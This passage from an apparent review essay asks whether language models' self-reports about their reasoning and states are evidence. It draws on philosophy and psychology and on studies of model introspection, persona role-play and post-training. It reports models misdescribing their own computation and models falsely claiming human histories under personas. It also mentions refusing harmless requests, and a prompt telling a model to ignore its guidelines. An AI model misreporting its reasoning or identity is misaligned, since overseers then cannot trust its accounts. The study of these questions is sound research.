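The appeal to reasons works better for other reports. Suppose a model recommends one of two apartments and says that the rent decided it. The obvious test is to change the rent and see whether the recommendation changes, which doesn't require examining the model's internals. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* uses a benchmark of 500 problems, each with two options described by four attributes, to test whether a model's explanation is connected to the structure of its behavior. A report that cites reasons can still be wrong, but the model's choices would often show this.

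### How far verbal behavior can anchor interpretability

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't understand a model by studying its internal parts alone. Their main target is research that looks inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions. One common method is to train a probe, a small separate network that predicts from a model's activations whether a claim is true. A successful probe doesn't show that the model believes the claim. The probe may be detecting whether the claim is widely believed, or the model may accept the claim only for present purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's story.

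Friedman and Duede would distinguish belief from acceptance by watching what happens when circumstances change. What someone merely accepts tends to vary with the stakes, while beliefs depend on the evidence.

This argument follows a 2017 neuroscience paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. A more detailed example is weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals across the whole fish. They did not learn until they watched the fish hunt that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they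 had missed.

Friedman and Duede count everything a language model does in a conversation as behavior, including its self-reports. But they call models' descriptions of their own activity "often misleading" and note that a model need not hold the beliefs it states. One of their examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about a subject, their stated views shifted significantly, and so did their choices. Friedman and Duede point out that we can describe this result without assuming that the models believe anything.

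They also suggest giving extra scrutiny to reports that are unusually storylike. Earlier work by Duede and others found that models' made-up answers read more like stories than their other answers do, so such reports may be more likely to be confabulations.

Their argument gives a model's words only part of the role that flight has in the study of feathers. A theory of Haiku's addition must explain the sums Haiku gets right and the mistakes it makes, but it doesn't have to explain what Haiku says about carrying. What Haiku says can still help researchers decide what to look for inside the model, just as the fish's hunting helped researchers choose which signals to try. But of the three things that someone might mean by "respecting" a report, Friedman and Duede's argument supports only explaining why the model gave it.

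### Who gives current models this authority

Velmans, Davidson, Moran and Bar-On all developed their accounts for people. Friedman and Duede write about current models, but they give the models no special authority about themselves. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever come much closer to granting it. Their *Introspective Machines* (2024) argues that language models may be able to introspect, and might even do it better than people.

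Millière and Buckner summarize a later argument of theirs, which starts from the observation that we routinely say a model answered our question and mean it literally. Answering a question makes sense only if there are beliefs and intentions behind it, so if we are justified in saying that the model answered, we are also justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions. The argument is controversial, and even if it succeeds, a model with beliefs could be wrong about how it adds, just as people can be.

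Dennett, who is usually on the other side of this debate, once made a similar claim about a robot. Hutto quotes him as saying that if Cog, a humanoid robot under development at MIT, ever mastered English, its statements about its own subjectivity would "trump" its makers' opinions, even if the makers had perfect information about its mechanism. Hutto disagrees and thinks such a performance would only show how ingenious the makers were. Dennett's claim concerned the robot's subjective point of view, so it doesn't follow that Cog would know better than its makers how its arithmetic worked.

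### Zakharova's objections

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova gives three reasons to deny that current language models introspect at all. She targets a deliberately undemanding definition by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, under which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way it can use to guide its behavior.

Zakharova argues first that introspection takes time, so the same subject has to exist throughout. According to the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone remains the same person over time through a chain of memories, beliefs and intentions, linked by the right kind of causes. Zakharova finds nothing like this in current models. Different data centers may handle different steps of one conversation, and she thinks a written record isn't enough to connect them. She compares a model's self-descriptions to a fictional character's diary, which may sound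 introspective even though the character doesn't exist.

However, more than the written record connects the steps, since a model describing how it reached an answer can also draw on the activations that produced it. This may not amount to a persisting subject in Parfit's sense, but it gives the reasoning a way to influence the report. Zakharova grants that models may have rich internal states, and that some people will think a subject could introspect even if it existed only for a moment.

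Zakharova's next objection is that introspection rules out mistakes about whose mental state it is. You can mistake anxiety for hunger, but it would be odd to think, in the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's words, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova argues that models lack it, and her example is an experiment in Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They asked a model to write something and then estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model was sometimes right, and they counted this as a minimal form of introspection.

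Zakharova replies that the model could have judged another system's text the same way. A person might likewise reread a paragraph they wrote about elephants and infer from its muddled style that they had been anxious. She suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text.

She seems right about the temperature experiment, but models don't always have to rely on text that anyone can read. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the concept injection experiments with large open models. In these experiments, researchers add a concept to a model's activations, so the model can't find it by reading the prompt. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. But they also confabulated concepts, so a model may be right that something happened and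 wrong about what it was.

Immunity to misidentification also matters less for reports about reasoning than it might seem, because it concerns whose state a report describes, not whether the description is accurate. Haiku correctly identified itself as the one that had added the numbers but misdescribed how it had done so.

Zakharova's last objection is that the definition covers too much. She imagines a house in which thermostats monitor every room, coordinate the heating and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors itself and uses the results to control what it does, but nobody would say it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that room temperatures aren't mental states. Zakharova replies that the monitoring might work the same way if they were, so the definition hasn't identified what is special about introspection.

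Supporters of the definition could make it stricter. Kammerer and Frankish already exclude scientists who learn about their own minds from brain scans or behavioral data, and the forum post *Introspection in LLMs* adds that introspection involves an "I" that has the attitudes in question. Supporters could also require grounding, but the thermostats would meet that requirement too.

The heating system doesn't introspect, but its updates are still good evidence about the rooms because they depend on the temperature. The owner can check this with a thermometer. A model's reports could be good evidence about its reasoning in the same way, even if Zakharova is right that it doesn't introspect. They would then deserve trust because someone had checked them, whereas we take a friend's word that she thinks it will rain.

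## The case for treating reports as revisable hypotheses

A listener can take a report seriously without believing it. This idea is the basis of Dennett's heterophenomenology, a name that means roughly "the study of how things seem to someone else". In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) imagines a visitor who bursts into his laboratory to warn him that the building is on fire. Dennett stays, writes down that the visitor believes this, and asks what it is like to believe it.

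He admits that this is a slightly creepy way to treat people. He takes the visitor's word about what the visitor believes, but leaves open whether there is a fire. Someone who treats self-reports as hypotheses does much the same with "I carried the 1". It is one possible account of how the speaker added, and other findings may confirm or overturn it.

### From experiences to utterances

Dennett separates four things that a researcher might take as data: a person's conscious experiences, their beliefs about those experiences, the judgments that put those beliefs into words, and the sounds they make or the buttons they press. Only the sounds and button presses are raw data. The researcher interprets them as statements, and the statements as expressions of belief, to compile a catalogue of the person's beliefs about their experiences. A theory of consciousness has to explain that catalogue.

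Dennett argues that the experiences themselves don't count as data. People can't tell anyone about experiences they don't believe they have, and when they believe in experiences they don't have, a theory has to explain the belief instead.

Dennett gives speakers complete authority over how things seem to them, but over nothing else: "You are not authoritative about what is happening in you." His example is masked priming, in which researchers flash a word on a screen and cover it almost at once with a pattern. People say they saw no word, yet when they have to complete a word beginning with "fri", they are more likely to write "fright" if the hidden word was "scared", and "frigid" if it was "cold". They may never have consciously seen the word, or they may have seen it and instantly forgotten it. They can't tell which by examining their experience, so Dennett records only that there seemed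 to be no word and leaves the rest to later research.

Carrying a one when adding is also a process that happens inside a person. On this account, even a person who reports carrying a one has authority only over whether it seemed to them that they did.

To apply the scheme to reasoning, we have to replace the experiences with whatever process produced the answer.

| What Dennett distinguishes | A person who has added 36 and 59 | A language model that has done so |
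|---|---|---|
| Experience | The steps the person went through | The computation that produced 95 |
| Belief | The person thinks they carried a one | Unclear |
| Judgment | "I carried the one", meant as a statement | The same words, read as a statement |
| Utterance | Sounds | Tokens |

The utterance is the easiest part of Dennett's method to carry over to AI. Tokens are a cleaner record than speech, but they are chosen partly by chance, so researchers should ask the same question many times. Reading the tokens as a statement also assumes that the model can communicate meaningfully. Dennett makes the same assumption about people, and he didn't design the method only for them. According to the philosopher Zahavi (2007), in *Killing the straw man*, the method should not prejudge whether the apparent subject is a conscious being, a liar, a computer or a dressed-up parrot.

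Belief is much harder. Dennett compares beliefs to horsepower, which measures an engine without referring to any part inside it. On this view, saying that someone believes something is a useful description of their overall state, not of the mechanism. In *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, the philosopher Piccinini calls this a thin sense of "belief" and contrasts it with a thick sense, in which a belief is a state that occurs in the head. People who deceive themselves may sincerely assert something without believing it in the thick sense. Piccinini thinks that a science of the mind needs thick beliefs and that we can't always infer them from what people say.

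We could say that Claude 3.5 Haiku believes, in the thin sense, that it carried a one. That would help us predict that it will keep talking about carrying, but it would tell us little about how it will add its next two numbers. To say that it believes this in the thick sense, we would need to find a state inside the network that represents the carry as having happened, and the model's report alone doesn't show that such a state exists.

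Piccinini suggests avoiding this problem by drawing conclusions from a report without first inferring what the speaker believes. When his daughter tells him she isn't hungry, he rarely concludes that she *believes* she isn't hungry. Depending on what else he knows, he may conclude that she isn't hungry or that she doesn't like the food. Researchers can likewise combine Haiku's report with their other evidence to draw a conclusion about its arithmetic, or perhaps only about the text it learned from. For models, this seems better than insisting on inferring a belief first.

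Dennett's reason for going no further than a person's beliefs is also weaker when reports are about computation instead of experience. He argued that any experiences beyond those beliefs are as inaccessible to the person as to everyone else. But a researcher may be able to trace a computation that the model never mentions. A report about computation is therefore easier to treat as a hypothesis than a report about experience, because there is something independent to check it against.

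### What people get wrong about their own reasons

One reason to treat reports as revisable hypotheses is that people are often wrong about why they do things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the most influential evidence for this. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked whether position might have affected it, nearly all of them said no.

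Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly. We also can't tell from the design which shoppers were influenced, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue more generally that the 1977 data are unconvincing once we consider what participants thought the experimenters wanted.

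Embarrassment is less likely to explain the results of an older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found did not help. Those people credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

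People also report influences that aren't there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86 percent of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

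In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which people defended choices they hadn't made. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time on only about 13 percent of these trials. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. Some explained their choice by a feature, such as earrings, that the woman they had chosen didn't have. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

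Such a feature can't have attracted them in the first place. But the trick had misled these people about which face they had chosen, whereas people explaining a choice normally know what they chose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

Michael Gazzaniga's studies of split-brain patients provide a more extreme example. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the best-known test, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. His right hand then picked a picture of a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, picked a picture of a shovel. The half that controlled his speech had not seen the snow, and he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need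 a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

One case can't establish how often people do this, but it shows that someone can explain an action fluently without any access to its cause. Haiku's situation differed in that the activations that produced 95 were still available when it wrote its explanation, so any failure to use them didn't come from a severed connection.

### Explanations from shared theories

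Nisbett and Wilson also proposed that people explain their own behavior by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with the people around them, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that no one she strongly disliked was there.

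Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that tests this idea. Women read a long file about a job applicant and rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would affect them.

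The readers' and observers' answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement. For intelligence, the readers' answers were accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, but the observers' were slightly more accurate, at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations with the real effects were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people are right when the usual theory happens to be right, and that even an accurate report isn't evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

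These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each compares averages for only five details, and averages can hide whether individual readers knew what had swayed them. Readers may also have had some self-knowledge even though their answers resembled the observers'. If a shared theory is correct, a person with real access to their own reasoning will give the same answer as an observer relying on the theory.

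"Carried the 1" is the kind of explanation Nisbett and Wilson would expect. They list explicit cultural rules among the sources of people's theories. Their example is a card player who explains playing a trump by saying they had no cards in the suit being played. Children learn the carrying rule just as explicitly, and for a person who adds by that rule, the explanation is correct. Nisbett and Wilson point out that reports based on shared theories usually go wrong because people apply a good theory to a case it doesn't fit. Haiku seems to have done this, since the schoolbook method is a good theory of how the people who wrote its training text add.

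### When people's reports are reliable

Three years later, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked the wrong questions at the wrong time. On their account, people can directly report only what they are attending to, which they hold in a short-term memory of perhaps four familiar items. They lose some of it if they wait, and when they have to report something they never attended to, such as a cause, they infer an answer.

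They therefore expect reports to be reliable when people speak during a task or immediately after it, and say what they are attending to without having to explain it. In their example, an experimenter wants to know whether someone used an intermediate goal to solve a problem. A "yes" to a direct question is weak evidence, since people could say yes without remembering anything. Naming the goal is better evidence, and mentioning it without prompting is better still.

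Reports that meet these conditions can be very accurate. In one card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule before placing each card and broke it on only 11 of 34,408 trials. By contrast, in one of the interviews in Nisbett and Wilson's paper, the interviewer began by telling participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asking why they supposed they had. Participants could not find out why they differed from other people by remembering their own thoughts, so they had to theorize. Ericsson and Simon also note that in Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, a detail people usually overlook.

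*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that the stockings study asks about the causes of a decision instead of the deciding itself. That objection may apply to the shoppers, who never weighed position as a reason, but it doesn't apply to Haiku, because a carry would have been a step in the addition, not an outside influence on it.

Newer research suggests that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options with several attributes, such as homes with different rents and locations, and then say how much each attribute had mattered. They compared these answers with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. Across five studies, the average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, which was higher than a sample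 of decision scientists had predicted. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified their overall method, two to three times as many as would be expected from guessing.

Participants did much worse in a student thesis on food choices (Farber, 2026). Only 12.9 percent of the 471 participants correctly named which of nine attributes mattered most to them, when guessing would give about 11 percent. But Farber inferred what mattered to each person from only 27 choices, so errors in that inference may explain some of the mismatch. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that even accurate answers don't prove direct access, because people may work out their habits from watching themselves choose.

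### Which model statements could qualify

A reasoning trace meets the timing condition, since the model writes it before the answer. However, Ericsson and Simon expect thinking aloud to slow people down without changing how they think, while a trace can be part of how a model reaches its answer. A trace is most like thinking aloud when the model only writes down an intermediate result, and least like it when the model comments on its own method, as Haiku did when it claimed to be using a calculator.

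Reports of a present internal state are a closer match to people's reports of what is in their short-term memory. The few dozen concepts that Gurnee and colleagues found Claude could report on and reason with resemble the contents of that memory. A researcher can also ask which concept is active now without asking for a cause. But the resemblance doesn't guarantee that Claude consults those concepts when it answers.

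Haiku's explanation came close to meeting the conditions, although after-the-fact explanations seem the least likely to meet them. The question followed the answer immediately, concerned one particular sum, and asked how the model had reached its answer, not why. Ericsson and Simon even count a carry among the things a person could report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head would attend to the 3 they carry from 7 × 5 = 35, whereas someone adding 3 and 4 would retrieve the 7 from memory and have no steps to describe. A person who gave the same explanation as Haiku would probably have been right.

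These conditions don't carry over to models unchanged, because they depend on a theory of human memory. Ericsson and Simon insist that researchers need such a theory, just as anyone who weighs things needs at least a rough theory of how scales work. For models, researchers would need a similar theory of which internal states can influence a model's self-descriptions, and when.

Ericsson and Simon treat verbal reports as data, just as they treat reaction times. A good theory of the person should account for what the person says, but it needn't treat the description as accurate or privileged. They are much more optimistic than Dennett about what researchers can learn from reports, but they agree with him that researchers shouldn't start by assuming the reports are true.

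### Do scientists really stay neutral?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that researchers don't practice the neutrality Dennett describes. In passages Dennett quotes, Goldman says they "rely substantially" on what people believe about their own experience. Dennett replies that if psychologists simply believed people's reports, Roger Shepard would have had no need to run the experiments he began around 1970. Shepard showed people two line drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object from different angles. Most said they answered by rotating one of the objects in their mind's eye. Their response times rose steadily with the angle between the drawings, as if practiced participants were rotating the image at about 60 degrees per second. Zenon Pylyshyn and others soon offered different explanations of the timing, and the argument was still going on decades later.

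This is a good reply for reports about mental processes, the kind that matters here. But it shows only that psychologists didn't think the reports settled the question. They could still have seen the reports as a reason to take rotation more seriously than other possibilities.

Chalmers defends this middle position, citing Velmans's proposal to trust reports of experience by default. Dennett challenged both of them to describe an experiment that this attitude would allow and his wouldn't. As Dennett quotes him, Chalmers conceded that there is none and said that the difference lies in how researchers interpret the results. That difference can still matter, because two researchers could run the same test on a report and end up with different confidence in it if one of them had given it more credence at the start.

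Even if Goldman and Chalmers are right about psychology, their argument gives no reason to believe a model's account of its reasoning by default. Psychologists came to rely on people's reports of how things look or feel after a long history of studying people, and they are people themselves. Researchers have compared models' accounts with the underlying computation in only a few cases, and in the addition example the account was partly wrong.

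Zahavi thinks Dennett misdescribes phenomenology, the tradition Dennett wants to replace. Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology in the early twentieth century to study how things appear to us from a first-person point of view. Dennett treats it as an unreliable kind of introspection by lone thinkers. Zahavi replies that the major phenomenologists all rejected introspection as their method. Husserl did ask philosophers to suspend their ordinary assumptions about the world, but he wanted them to examine how trees, paintings and other people appear to us rather than to look inward. Phenomenologists also expected others to check and correct their descriptions.

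Zahavi seems right about the history, and his correction makes phenomenology less of a rival to the hypothesis view than Dennett supposed. Someone who studies how a tree appears from different sides doesn't claim to know what causes the appearance. Phenomenology therefore offers little support for treating "I carried the 1" as data.

Zahavi also doubts that Dennett is really neutral, since Dennett begins by leaving open whether experiences exist and ends by denying that they have the qualities people think they have. Zahavi says that occasional errors in mammograms wouldn't make a doctor neutral about whether breast cancer exists. That is a fair criticism of Dennett's views on consciousness, but a doctor who is certain that breast cancer exists can still doubt that a particular patient has it, and may order a biopsy. Similarly, nobody doubts that some process produced Haiku's 95, but it is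 still an open question whether the model's account of that process is correct.

Another of Zahavi's arguments is a reason not to trust models. He argues that researchers couldn't interpret other people's reports without drawing on their own experience. We probably do understand "I carried the 1" by recalling what carrying is like for us. This usually helps us understand another person, but with a language model it can lead us to assume a familiar mental process that the words alone don't justify.

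The idea of reports as hypotheses survives these objections better than the rest of Dennett's method. Researchers can record what a model writes about its reasoning and test it without first deciding whether the model believes it. They also don't have to treat the model as an authority on how its reasoning seemed to it, since the reasoning may not have seemed any way to it at all. But calling a report a hypothesis doesn't establish how likely it is to be true before anyone tests it. The women who read the job application were right about what affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence and wrong about what affected how much they liked the applicant. If Nisbett and Wilson are correct, the women arrived at both answers in the same way.

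## The case for giving reports no weight

An explanation built from shared theories is at least right when the theories are right. A more skeptical view is that a model's statements about itself are evidence only of its training text and later training. On this view, "I carried the 1" reflects how people are taught arithmetic and is no evidence of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added the numbers.

### Characters and markers

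The AI researcher Murray Shanahan published the best-known version of this view in a 2023 article with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. They compare a model to an actor who can play any character found in its training text. In their account, when a chatbot writes "I", the word refers to the character of the helpful assistant, whose thoughts and history needn't match anything in the program.

Their example is the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks with it. A model may say that it has thought of something and answer every question consistently, but if the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits the same clues. The model would then have said "I've thought of something" only because players say that at that point in the game. The example doesn't show that models never choose silently, since Gurnee and colleagues found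 patterns inside Claude for numbers it never wrote down.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) measured how readily models adopt a character's history. Sixteen open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answered questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" When given no role, or the role of an AI assistant, they acknowledged being an AI in more than 99 percent of answers. When given the role of a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, musician or shop owner, they did so in 36.2 percent, and some models playing neurosurgeons described going to medical school.

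The prompts had assigned the models these human careers, so the models were partly following instructions. Diep then added one sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." Acknowledgments rose from 22.7 to 66.6 percent, while a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised them only to 26.2 percent. The models could describe themselves correctly, but whether they did depended largely on the prompt.

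The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a related difficulty the gaming problem. Researchers who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for markers, such as whether it tends its wounds. An octopus can't have learned these markers from human writing, but a language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people describe their feelings and discuss what would convince them that someone else has feelings. The model can reproduce the markers whether or not it has the feelings, even without any intention to deceive, so the likelihood ratio of its report falls toward 1.

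Birch is writing about sentience, but the problem also affects reports about reasoning wherever the training text contains a stock description, such as "carrying the one." The problem is much less serious for a report that the training text couldn't supply, such as a report of which concept a researcher has just added to the model's activations.

### Tracing a sentence to its source

A 2026 study traced self-descriptions back through the training of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had released checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training). The study used forty test items, fixed in advance and mostly about consciousness and feelings. It tested 34 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 32 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model with about a billion, and OLMo 2 after each of three steps of post-training. It also tested a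 Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to check whether size affected the results. The models wrote about 90,000 continuations in total.

The author also counted telltale phrases in four collections of text. The Pile, which Pythia was trained on, dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. Dolma, which approximates OLMo 2's pretraining text, includes some of these transcripts. The other two are the example conversations and the pairs of better and worse replies used in OLMo 2's post-training. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

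| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Paired replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

OLMo 2 did not pick up the chatbot's standard denial from the web, though the author had expected it to. One test item compared the probabilities of six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have". At the end of four trillion tokens of pretraining, "access" had 96 percent of the probability and "feelings" had about 0.1 percent. After only about 0.65 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, "feelings" had 25 percent, about the same as "access".

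In the next step, preference optimization, a model learns to favor the better of two replies. This hardly changed the probability of "feelings", but affirmative answers to a set of direct questions, mostly about the model's experiences, fell from 25 to 12 percent.

In pretraining, the models had learned to write about chatbots, but not as one. Pythia described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and inspection showed that all 62 were accidents. OLMo 2's pretraining checkpoints did so in 765 of 40,000, but in 74 percent of those cases the model had been prompted to write the next line of a story about a chatbot.

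The finished OLMo 2 model gave descriptions of itself that couldn't all be true. Asked "Are you conscious?", it answered no in 23 of 25 attempts. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with details such as birdsong and a walk by the river.

Its answers also depended on the markers that chat programs use to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, which users never see. When the author removed these markers, leaving plain text, the model's references to itself as an AI fell from 34 to 5 percent of continuations, and affirmative answers to the direct questions rose from 8 to 32 percent. Plain text is unfamiliar to a model trained on chats, which may explain some of the change. But post-training seems to have taught the model to give this self-description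 mainly in the assistant's turn of a conversation.

The percentages are rough because a program sorted the answers by keywords in only the first 300 characters of each. This imprecision matters little for contrasts as large as 23 denials against 19 affirmations.

### Reference and causation

The author applies two conditions to decide whether such statements are evidence for what they report. The first is *reference*, which requires a first-person statement to be about the system that makes it. The philosopher John Perry illustrated the difficulty with a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, until he realizes that he is making the mess himself. Until then he knew that somebody was making a mess, but he couldn't have put it in the first person.

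Models that have only been pretrained fail this condition, because their "I" refers to whichever character the text calls for. The author doesn't extend this claim to post-trained models, because "I" in an assistant's turn may well refer to the system that is running.

The second condition is *causation*, which means the state must have helped produce the report. If someone tells you it is raining, their words are evidence because the rain is part of why they spoke. An old recording of the same words isn't evidence of today's weather. This condition is essentially what *Emergent Introspective Awareness* calls grounding, and testing it requires changing the state while keeping the prompt the same.

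Post-training doesn't ensure that a model's reports about its internal state are accurate. Anyone choosing between two replies sees only the text, so they can't favor the accurate one. If OLMo 2 did have experiences, preference optimization would not have corrected its denials of them.

The same reasoning applies to a model that claims experiences, so trained denials prove as little as trained affirmations. Someone who quotes a chatbot's stated fear of being shut down as a sign of suffering is in effect quoting its training text, and so is a company that quotes a chatbot's denial of experiences to reassure people. The author concedes that this argument doesn't weaken the position of a skeptic who never relied on the denials.

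The author concludes that these reports have not been shown to meet the causation condition, not that they fail it. The study doesn't include an experiment that changes an internal state to see whether the reports change too. The reports' dependence on wording is some evidence against them, but other things could also affect them.

The author also explains that a convincing experiment would first need to identify the state a model reports without relying on the reports themselves. Other researchers had found a "consciousness" direction in a model's activations by comparing replies that claimed consciousness with replies that denied it. Adding this direction made the model claim to be conscious. But since they had defined the direction by the reports, the result shows only that the reports depend on a tendency to make them.

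### A study that reversed its conclusion

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, came closer to an experiment of that kind. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were at each turn of a conversation. They also built a separate measure from each model's activations. For happiness, they had the model answer neutral questions under instructions designed to make it happy or sad. The difference in activations between the two gave them a probe for happiness, which they could use to score the model during other conversations.

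In April 2026 the paper was titled *Quantitative Introspection* and reached a favorable conclusion. Most of the work used one model with 3 billion parameters in 40 conversations. The model's ratings rose and fell with the probe's score taken just before the question, with correlations from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the ratings shifted too. They called this introspection and reported that it improved with model size for two of the four states.

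The current version covers eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 100 conversations per model. Martorell and Bianchi also built the probes differently, to keep a few very large activations from dominating them, and took a further reading as the model began its answer. They found that asking the question changes the state. The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question and much more strongly to its state afterwards. Each rating was as strongly related to the probes for other states as to the probe for its own. The ratings also changed little when the model was asked instead how happy the *user* seemed, and larger models did no better.

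Since the models, the conversations and the probes all changed, comparing the two versions can't show which change caused the results to differ. The earlier version had one visible weakness. When comparing model sizes, Martorell and Bianchi left out cases in which pushing the activations moved the rating the wrong way, reasoning that the probe must be faulty. They may be right, but this exclusion also removed cases in which the reports might have been at fault.

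The one finding that survived was that pushing the activations moved the ratings in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings, unlike a recording, depend on something inside the model. But they are poor evidence of whether the model is happy, because its happiness ratings follow interest just as closely and hardly change when the question is about somebody else. A report can therefore satisfy the causation condition, at least loosely, and still deserve very little weight.

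### Questionnaires and behavior

Self-reports about habits are easier to check, because researchers can watch what a model does. Earlier studies had found that models' answers to human personality tests predict their behavior poorly, but the tests may have asked the wrong questions. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answers were highly consistent and reflected five broad traits.

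Contreras then collected 2,500 samples of the models' ordinary writing. Other language models rated the samples, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The judging models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the people's ratings, compared with 0.09 for the original models' descriptions of themselves.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Models that described themselves as long-winded tended to be so, with a correlation of 0.40. That correlation is uncertain, because its margin of error includes zero and it depended heavily on OpenAI's models. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions agreed much better with the ratings from AI judges (0.53) than with those from people (0.18), so a researcher who had used only AI judges would have thought the self-descriptions far more accurate.

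With only 25 models, many of them related, Contreras can't rule out modest correlations. The models may also behave differently when answering questionnaires than when chatting. That would explain the mismatch but do little to make the reports more credible, since we would expect the same thing if the role-play account were right. However, the results concern general habits, and a model that misjudges its habits could still be right about a particular calculation.

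### Do the results carry over to larger models?

The models in the tracing study are tiny by current standards, but its finding about where self-descriptions come from seems to hold for larger ones. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models with 0.6 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training raised scores for things like warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning in 62 of the 67 models they could compare before and after it.

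Post-training had a less uniform effect on admissions of distress, flaws and loss of control. Size made almost no difference to these admissions among pretrained models (a correlation of 0.11), but larger post-trained models tended to admit less (−0.42). One model with 35 billion parameters fell from 0.47 to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale after post-training, although it still readily attributed such states to a simulated person.

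Plisiecki and colleagues noticed the pattern with model size only after collecting their data, so other researchers need to confirm it. They also had to question pretrained models in a different format, which may account for part of the difference between models before and after post-training. Still, nothing in their results suggests that post-training stops influencing how models describe themselves as the models get larger. Contreras's questionnaire results point the same way, since they came from some of the leading models of early 2026.

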